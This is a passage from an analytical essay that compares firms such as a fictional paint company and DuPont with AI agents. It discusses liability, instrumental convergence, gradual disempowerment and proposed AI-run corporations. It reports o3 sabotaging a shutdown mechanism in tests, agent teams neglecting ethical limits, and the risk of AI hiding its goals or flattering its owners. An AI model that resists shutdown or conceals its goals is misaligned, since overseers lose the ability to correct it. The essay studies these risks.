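DuPont eventually paid, and it stopped using PFOA in 2013. Shapira and Zingales chose the company because it seemed an unlikely culprit. That makes the case more worrying, but we can't tell from one company how often this happens.

### When a parent company doesn't have to pay

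Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used a change in who pays for pollution to study thousands of companies. Large firms often own their factories through subsidiaries, and limited liability usually protects a parent company as it does other shareholders.

Suppose Wharf Paints has a subsidiary with assets of £10 million. There is a 10% chance that the subsidiary's waste will leak and cost £40 million to clean up, and a £2 million lining would prevent this. If Wharf Paints has to pay for the whole clean-up, its expected loss without the lining is £4 million, so it buys the lining. But if it can lose only the subsidiary's assets, its expected loss is £1 million, and it saves money by taking the risk.

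American law lets the EPA make polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, and the worst sites cost an average of $43 million each. Before 1998, courts in some parts of the country made a parent company pay for an insolvent subsidiary's cleanup if the parent controlled the subsidiary or could have controlled it. That year, the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had run the polluting facility directly.

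Akey and Appel compared factories where this ruling gave parent companies more protection with factories where the courts had already applied a narrow rule. The sample covered 6,953 parent companies. They made the comparison among factories with the same parent and among factories that used the same chemicals, so a parent's general policy or a change in how industry used a chemical is unlikely to explain the results.

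In the five years after the ruling, the newly protected factories released 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground than the others. They made 15% to 17% fewer pollution-reducing changes to their production processes, but didn't produce noticeably more or employ more people. The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries with weaker finances, where a parent's liability matters most. Around the time of the court hearing, the most affected parent companies rose in value by about 1%.

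This is stronger evidence than the DuPont case that financial incentives cause pollution, because the firms didn't choose the ruling. It also suggests that this one rule had a modest effect, since most of the waste would have gone into the ground anyway and most efforts to prevent pollution continued. The figures measure the weight of the waste, not how many people it harmed.

Making polluters pay after the event also works only if they have the money. The EPA claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical and $3.6 billion from the mining company Asarco, but both went bankrupt and the agency recovered only a fraction of those amounts.

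### Whose interests count?

The parent companies' shareholders gained from the *Bestfoods* ruling, at least in the value of their shares. But shareholders have other interests too. If Ruth rents out a cottage by the river, the smell of solvent may cost her more in rent than she gains from her shares in Wharf Paints. A worker whose pension fund owns shares in his employer may gain a few pounds but lose his job when the company closes his factory.

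Many investors also own shares in competing companies. Suppose Wharf Paints and a rival each sell 22,500 tins at £55. A tin costs £10 to make, so each company earns £1,012,500. Wharf Paints then increases its sales to 32,500 tins, which brings the price down to £45 for both companies. Its profit rises by £125,000, but the rival's falls by £225,000. An investor who owns 10% of each company loses £10,000 overall, even though Wharf Paints became more profitable.

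Boatyards, however, benefit from the competition between the two companies. The investor would prefer them to compete less, which would mean higher prices for boatyards. So a company that served its shareholders' wider interests, and not just its own share price, might do less damage to the river but charge its customers more.

A shareholder vote wouldn't always protect the river either. Shapira and Zingales thought DuPont's shareholders would have been unlikely to stop the pollution if they had voted on it in 1984. One large shareholder had too much money at stake, and the others probably wouldn't have heard the whole truth before the vote.

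A corporation can conflict with human interests when people inside it gain by harming people outside it, but it could also pursue a goal that harms everyone in it. Suppose Wharf Paints' bonuses and loan agreements commit it to selling 10% more paint every year. The workers hate the night shifts, Tom is exhausted, and the shareholders would rather have bigger dividends. Each goes along with it because nobody can change the arrangements alone.

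A firm like that would be much closer to the machine that escapes its makers' control. It might also be easier to fix, because everyone inside has a reason to change the goal, and the board could quickly meet to renegotiate the loan. When insiders profit from the harm, they don't have that reason, so outsiders have to rely on courts, regulators or the consciences of the people in charge.

The studies of pollution mostly show insiders gaining at outsiders' expense. DuPont moved its female workers away from PFOA after the study of birth defects and set strict limits on its employees' exposure. The 1984 memo discussed whether workers' exposure was within those limits but gave no such assurance about nearby residents. The two groups overlapped, though, because some of the tap water DuPont tested that year came from its employees' homes.

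## How firms compare with artificial agents

DuPont needed chemists to run its plant, executives to approve the plan and lawyers to deal with regulators. An artificial agent might need none of them, which is probably the most important difference between a firm and the machine in the paperclip story. Critics of the comparison add that an AI system could think faster than a firm, copy itself, coordinate its copies perfectly, redesign itself and pursue a single goal without wavering. Some of these differences were already real in late 2026, but others describe an imagined machine better than any existing system.

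### Speed and copying

Suppose a ferry operator asks Wharf Paints for a price on 5,000 tins of a new primer. A chemist has to check the recipe, the accountant has to cost it and Tom has to approve the price. Each needs only an hour, but the request sits in three inboxes and the reply takes two weeks. Hiring more people wouldn't help much, because each step has to wait for the one before. A rival that gave the whole job to AI agents could reply within minutes, but a government would also find it harder to keep up with that firm.

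The advantage applies only to thinking. The rival's test panels still need eight weeks in salt water, and its agents slow down whenever a person has to approve something.

A bigger difference is that AI models can be copied, unlike employees. If Wharf Paints' best chemist has too much to do, the company has to find someone else, train them and hope they stay. An AI company can run a thousand copies of its best model as soon as it has enough chips. Teams of AI agents are already common, and *How to Count AIs* cites a model that can direct up to 100 others on one task.

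Accurate copying should also make selection stronger. Much of what makes an ordinary firm good disappears when experienced staff leave or a rival imitates it badly, so selection has little to build on. A copied AI agent starts with the abilities and habits of the original, so competition among firms run by such agents could change an industry much more than the weak selection economists have measured so far.

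Running more copies of an AI model doesn't bring proportionally better ideas. Suppose the scores of ideas for a primer follow a bell curve, with an average of 100 and about two thirds between 80 and 120. If ten people each suggest one idea independently and the company picks the best, the chosen idea will score about 131 on average. With a hundred people the figure is about 150, and with a thousand about 165, so the last 900 people add only 15 points. Adding copies of one AI model would probably help less than adding people, because the copies tend to have similar ideas.

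The company also has to recognise the best idea. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a mistake to human experts but turned out to be crucial. A committee of good players would probably have rejected it. If an idea is easy to test, the company can recognise it without understanding it. Wharf Paints can test a recipe by leaving a painted panel in salt water, even if none of its chemists understands the recipe.

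### Self-improvement

Wharf Paints can train its staff or change their bonuses, but it can't redesign their brains. Companies mostly try to think better by adding procedures, which can easily slow them down. AI developers can change the system that does the thinking. If a new model's typical idea scored 165, one copy would match the thousand people.

By late 2026, AI wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies and did a growing share of their research, so it was already helping to build its successors. It is less clear how fast this will go. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (AI Impacts) points out that technology has long helped to improve technology, and that finding a feedback loop does not show that it is fast.

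### Do copies cooperate?

An AI system whose copies cooperated perfectly would avoid the office politics that slow firms down, but the AI teams in one recent study did not work that way. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks, some set in a consultancy and others in a software company. The teams did better at the business goals but kept less closely to the ethical standards set for them.

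Transcripts of the work suggested two reasons. Each agent in a team focused on its own part of the task and overlooked ethical limits that applied to the whole. Agents that behaved well also failed to correct the ones that didn't.

Suppose one employee of a paint company looks up the cheapest way to get rid of solvent, another books the tanker and a third updates the budget. Perhaps nobody asks whether the solvent should go into the river. Shen and colleagues found the same kind of failure in a team of artificial agents, which suggests that some of the harm firms do comes from dividing up work rather than from human greed.

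Copies of a model may have different goals. *How to Count AIs* describes two copies, one told to book the user a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. They might cooperate or fight over the user's money. Copies with identical instructions can also conflict if their goal is "indexical", meaning that it counts only if the agent achieves it itself. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when a friend does it. Similarly, a model whose goal is to be the one that helps the user has a reason to stop its copies from helping instead.

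AI agents in 2026 were less single-minded than the AI in the paperclip story, because their goals came from a mixture of training, instructions and stored memories that nobody fully controlled. Firms don't have a single goal either, since a director may reject a profitable plan because she fears prison or is about to retire. But her other goals come from her life outside the company, which an AI agent lacks unless its developers give it something similar.

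### Do firms seek power?

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals tend to seek the same means, such as survival, resources and influence. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, explains the reasoning. A paperclip maximiser, for example, can't make paperclips if it no longer exists, and almost any other goal gives an agent the same reason to survive. The maximiser also has a reason to stop anyone changing its goal, since it will make fewer paperclips if it no longer wants them. Money, information and open options are useful for nearly any goal.

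This reasoning can work even if an observer knows nothing about the agent's goal. Suppose the agent is equally likely to prefer any of three possible outcomes, A, B and C. One choice today keeps A and B open, and the other leads only to C. There is a two in three chance that the agent will make the first choice. If there were 100 outcomes and one choice kept 99 of them open, the chance would be 99%.

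Tarsney concludes that the thesis contains some truth but often predicts little. If Wharf Paints can choose between £1 million and an exclusive patent, nobody can say which would give it more power without knowing what it wants to do. The thesis is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and no firm is in that position.

An agent also won't necessarily do whatever it takes to get something useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money helps people with most of their goals, but it doesn't follow that they would rob a bank if they could get away with it, because they also care about fairness, the law and other people. To show that AI will try to disempower humanity, one must show both that power would be useful to it and that its goals would put enough weight on power, and little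 enough on the harm, for it to try.

Firms are a good test of this distinction, because money and influence are useful to nearly all of them. Many try to survive by borrowing, cutting staff and selling assets. But suppose Wharf Paints earns £20,000 a year, and its shareholders could close it, sell its assets and share out £600,000. At a 5% return elsewhere, that money would earn them £30,000 a year. They would do better to close the company, even if it could have carried on for decades. Shareholders sometimes liquidate healthy companies for this kind of reason. Their goal isn't indexical to Wharf Paints, since they don't mind which company earns their money.

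Firms also routinely give resources away as dividends, even though keeping the cash would make them safer. A machine that maximized its resources would never do this. Firms' efforts to gain influence fit the thesis better, though lobbying usually changes little.

Some founders work hard to protect a company's goals, as Anthropic's did with its trust and special share. Yet many boards recommend takeovers that will end their company's independence. If a bidder offers £13 a share for a paint maker whose shares trade at £10, most shareholders will probably sell, and the new owner may turn the factory into a warehouse. Managers who resist a bid may be protecting their jobs rather than the company's purpose.

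Firms therefore seem to seek power mainly when it benefits the people who control them. This supports Thorstad's distinction, but it is weaker evidence about AI agents, which have no shareholders who want to spend the money. For more direct evidence, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to suppose that it was superintelligent and aimed only to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused to give everyone tumours to speed up its research.

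But a model's chat responses are a poor guide to its actions. *How to Count AIs* describes an experiment in which o3, another older OpenAI model, sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down in 79 of 100 initial trials. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the researchers told them that no other copy existed and they would never run again. This looks like small-scale instrumental convergence, though avoiding a shutdown is very far from seeking power over humanity.

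### Restraints that work through people

A firm can do something terrible only if people are willing to carry it out. Suppose that burning down a rival's factory would be worth £5 million to Wharf Paints. Tom, a manager there, might get a £20,000 bonus for arranging it, but he would risk ten years in prison. The shareholders could offer him more, but then they would risk prison too. The gap between Tom's interests and the shareholders' protects the rival here, although economists usually count such a gap as a cost.

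Employees can refuse to take part or tell someone. If a scheme needs 20 people, and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Real employees don't decide independently. They may all fear for their jobs, or each may see only a small part of the scheme. Several people at DuPont knew enough about PFOA to be worried, but the pollution continued for decades.

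Identical AI agents could make this problem worse. If 20 employees each have an independent 5% chance of reporting wrongdoing, the chance that at least one reports it is 64%. If 20 copies of a model always make the same choice in the same situation, the chance stays at 5%. Developers can try to train a model that always refuses, which would be safer than relying on 20 employees, but any flaw in the training will affect all 20 copies.

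Customers can restrain a firm by leaving if they know what it is doing and have somewhere else to go. A firm also has to deal with rivals and governments whose staff are about as clever as its own. If Wharf Paints tries to deceive a regulator, the official reading its report can think as fast as the person who wrote it, and a competitor may have reason to expose the lie. An AI system far better than people at strategy would face no equals unless other AI systems of similar ability opposed it. Several leading AI companies were competing in late 2026, so such opposition was at least possible.

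### Two opposite conclusions

Some people conclude that AI will be manageable because firms are. In her essay, Grace gives a careful version of this idea by applying a standard argument for AI catastrophe to corporations. Corporations pursue goals that differ from humanity's, it is hard to give them better ones, and they can do things that no individual can. By the same reasoning as for AI, they should take control of the future, with terrible results. Hardly anyone expects this, so Grace says that the argument "proves too much".

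Grace considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern and doesn't infer that AI is safe. But Grace argues that people who fear AI and not corporations should explain the difference in their argument. AI Impacts suggests three possible answers: corporations are made of humans, who can rein them in somewhat; they are not smart enough; or they are not coherent enough.

The first answer is the strongest, because much of the restraint on firms comes from the people inside them. Anyone who argues that AI will be manageable because firms are would have to show that these restraints will carry over. They may carry over to an AI agent that works slowly enough for people to check its plans and needs their approval to carry them out, but people use AI agents largely to avoid checking and approving everything.

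Firms may also be the wrong organisations to compare with artificial agents. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* replies to Grace that the American and Chinese governments are much more powerful than any company, and that the largest risks should come from the most powerful organisations. Governments have fought world wars and built thousands of nuclear weapons, so the history of human organisations is much less reassuring when it includes governments.

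DuPont's pollution shows that firms can be dangerous, but it doesn't show that advanced AI is harmless or very unlikely. People who conclude that firms are the real danger and that worrying about AI is a distraction need a separate argument for that. The two dangers also overlap, because companies build the most capable AI systems and decide when to release them. A company that would ignore a warning about its chemicals might also ignore one about its AI model.

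### An economy without people

Both conclusions become harder to defend if AI replaces the people inside firms. Employees still receive roughly half of US gross domestic income as pay and benefits. That share has been declining since about 1970, long before AI could do most office work, so a further fall would not by itself prove that AI is replacing workers.

In *Ascended Economy?*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor of the batteries wants to improve the world, the workers want to support their families and the chief executive wants a yacht. The shareholders are saving for retirement, and the customer is a mother who drives her child to football practice.

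The company then replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with an AI, because each change raises profits. An automated investment fund buys the shares. Eventually the batteries go into lorries that carry materials between other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, the economy could keep growing without benefiting anyone.

Two companies would be enough to start such a loop. One makes mining robots out of steel, and the other uses the robots to mine more steel. If every ten robots mine enough steel to build eleven, the companies can trade with each other and grow by 10% a round without any human customers.

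Alexander himself raised the main objection, which is that nobody would have a reason to create a loop of companies that served nobody. The first companies have to sell to people, and later ones sell to companies that sell to people. People also ultimately own the shares. Such a loop would therefore have to begin by accident.

Alexander thought that an economy could also gradually stop serving people if enough layers of companies separated them from production. If each company puts 99% of its effort into its customer's real needs and wastes the rest, only about 37% of the effort still serves people after a hundred layers. Alexander didn't predict this future, partly because he expected superintelligent AI to arrive before such an economy could form.

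### Losing influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of society without any AI system seizing it. People influence institutions openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also because institutions need them. Companies need workers and governments need taxpayers, so neither can neglect people completely. As AI replaces human labour and judgement, institutions will need people less, and votes and purchases may become less effective too.

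Suppose Wharf Paints employs 200 people in a small town. The council listens to them because they vote and because the company can't make paint if they walk out. If robots and AI agents take over their jobs, they can still vote, but they can no longer stop production by striking. The council may come to depend on the company's taxes more than on anything the residents do.

The main objection, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, is that people would still own the companies. Suppose Wharf Paints pays its 200 workers £5 million a year and makes a profit of £1 million. It then replaces them with AI that costs £2 million a year, so its profit rises to £4 million. If the AI supplier has no costs, the whole £6 million still goes to people, as owners of one company or the other, but the former workers get none of it unless they own shares.

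This would concentrate wealth and power in fewer hands without disempowering everyone. The essay argues that the remaining owners would lose control only if their AI were misaligned, for example if it gradually steered decisions away from what they wanted. Its author guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is one-tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

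The objection is sound but limited, and it won't reassure the 200 workers. It also holds only if owners understand what their AI is doing. The essay describes how they might stop trying to understand it, because people could come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down what they are losing.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society moving towards disaster without meaningful opposition. In their account, each change makes the next one worse. Jedlička expects some changes to provoke resistance instead, as people form movements and demand new laws. They may act long before AI has replaced them, because people respond to what they expect. Similarly, a false rumour that a bank is failing can cause it to fail by leading customers to withdraw their money.

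Resistance makes a smooth decline less likely, but it doesn't guarantee that the resisters will win, because strikes work only when someone needs the strikers' labour. The best time to resist would be before AI can do most of the work, when the danger is hardest to see.

### Companies run by AI

In *How to Count AIs*, Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib expect AI agents to run businesses and want the law to prepare for it. They propose an "A-corp", which would have publicly recorded human owners and AI managers. It could own property, make contracts and go to court. An AI would need a secure digital certificate for anything it did on an A-corp's behalf, so that anyone harmed by its actions could find out which A-corp was responsible and who owned it.

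The A-corp proposal is meant to control AI agents through instrumental convergence. Whatever the agents want, they need money and computing power to get it. If a court can take these away, the agents have a reason to obey the law even if they don't care about it. An A-corp's managers also have a reason to share control only with agents whose goals match theirs, because an agent with other goals could spend everything. A-corps that trust the wrong agents will tend to run out of money and disappear, leaving the ones that pursue a consistent set of goals.

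The most serious objection is that A-corps would give money and legal power to agents that might be hiding their real goals. An A-corp could behave well for years, then turn against people once it was rich enough. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib reply that such agents would try to gather resources anyway, in ways that are harder to see. They also think other A-corps would help stop a dangerous one, because those A-corps would benefit from a stable legal order. Governments could tax A-corps and share the proceeds, and voters could ban them from critical industries.

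These replies depend on legal penalties and politics, which often fail to control ordinary firms. DuPont's penalties came decades too late, and limited liability can leave a company little reason to worry about claims larger than its assets. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib would let courts make an A-corp's owners pay if the owners had given it too little capital. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, the voters who are supposed to control A-corps will be losing influence just as A-corps become important.

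Selection for consistent goals could also remove one of the best safeguards. Wharf Paints is easier to restrain because Tom is afraid of prison and a clerk might talk to a reporter. The A-corps most likely to survive would have no such people inside. Their human owners could still take out the money and close them down, but only after noticing that something was wrong.
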